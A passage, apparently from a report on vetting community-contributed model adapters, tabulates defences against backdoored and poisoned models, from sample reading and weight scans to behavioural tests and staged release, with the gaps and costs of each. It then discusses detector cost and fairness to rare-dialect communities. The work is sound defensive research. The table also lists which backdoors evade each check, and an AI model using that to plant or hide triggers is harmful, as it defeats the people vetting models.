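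| Reading a sample of the texts | Gibberish and crude attacks | Rare or fluent poison | About a day for 100 long documents |
| Safe file format | Code hidden in the weights file | Backdoors, harmful templates and scripts | Very little |
| Signed record of origin | Fake copies and later changes | Problems the signer doesn't know about | Some record-keeping and care of the signing key |
| Weight scan | Backdoors like those used to build the scan | New or disguised ones | High, unless the operator pays |
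| Behavioural tests | Broad misbehaviour and triggers that are ordinary topics | Secret triggers | Members' time to write questions and judge answers |
| Treating advice as untrusted text | Many instructions hidden in comments | False but persuasive claims | None, since the operator does it |
| Limited permissions | Damage outside the conversation | Misleading answers | None, since the operator does it |
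| Staged release | Faults that show up in early use, before they reach everyone | Triggers that nobody has used yet | A delay, and members' time to check answers |

In a staged release, the operator might first show the model's comments only to members, then use them for 1% of relevant questions, and then for all relevant questions. The operator should keep the previous version ready in case something goes wrong.

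Weight scans are the hardest to afford. The detector by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues needs 500 adapters for every starting model, which would take three weeks to train on one processor at an hour each. Bulut's weight summary needs clean fine-tuned models for comparison, and an open model run locally in place of the stronger reviewer found none of the 47 backdoored models. An operator could build one detector for each starting model and use it for every contributor, or a federation of communities could share the cost. If each community had to pay for its own scan, the smallest ones would probably stay out.

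The detector may also be unfair to small communities. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues took their clean examples from standard datasets of material such as instructions, questions and code. A clean adapter for a rare dialect might look unusual beside them. Before using such a detector to reject anything, the operator would need to expand the clean examples with adapters trained on texts that members of several communities had checked.
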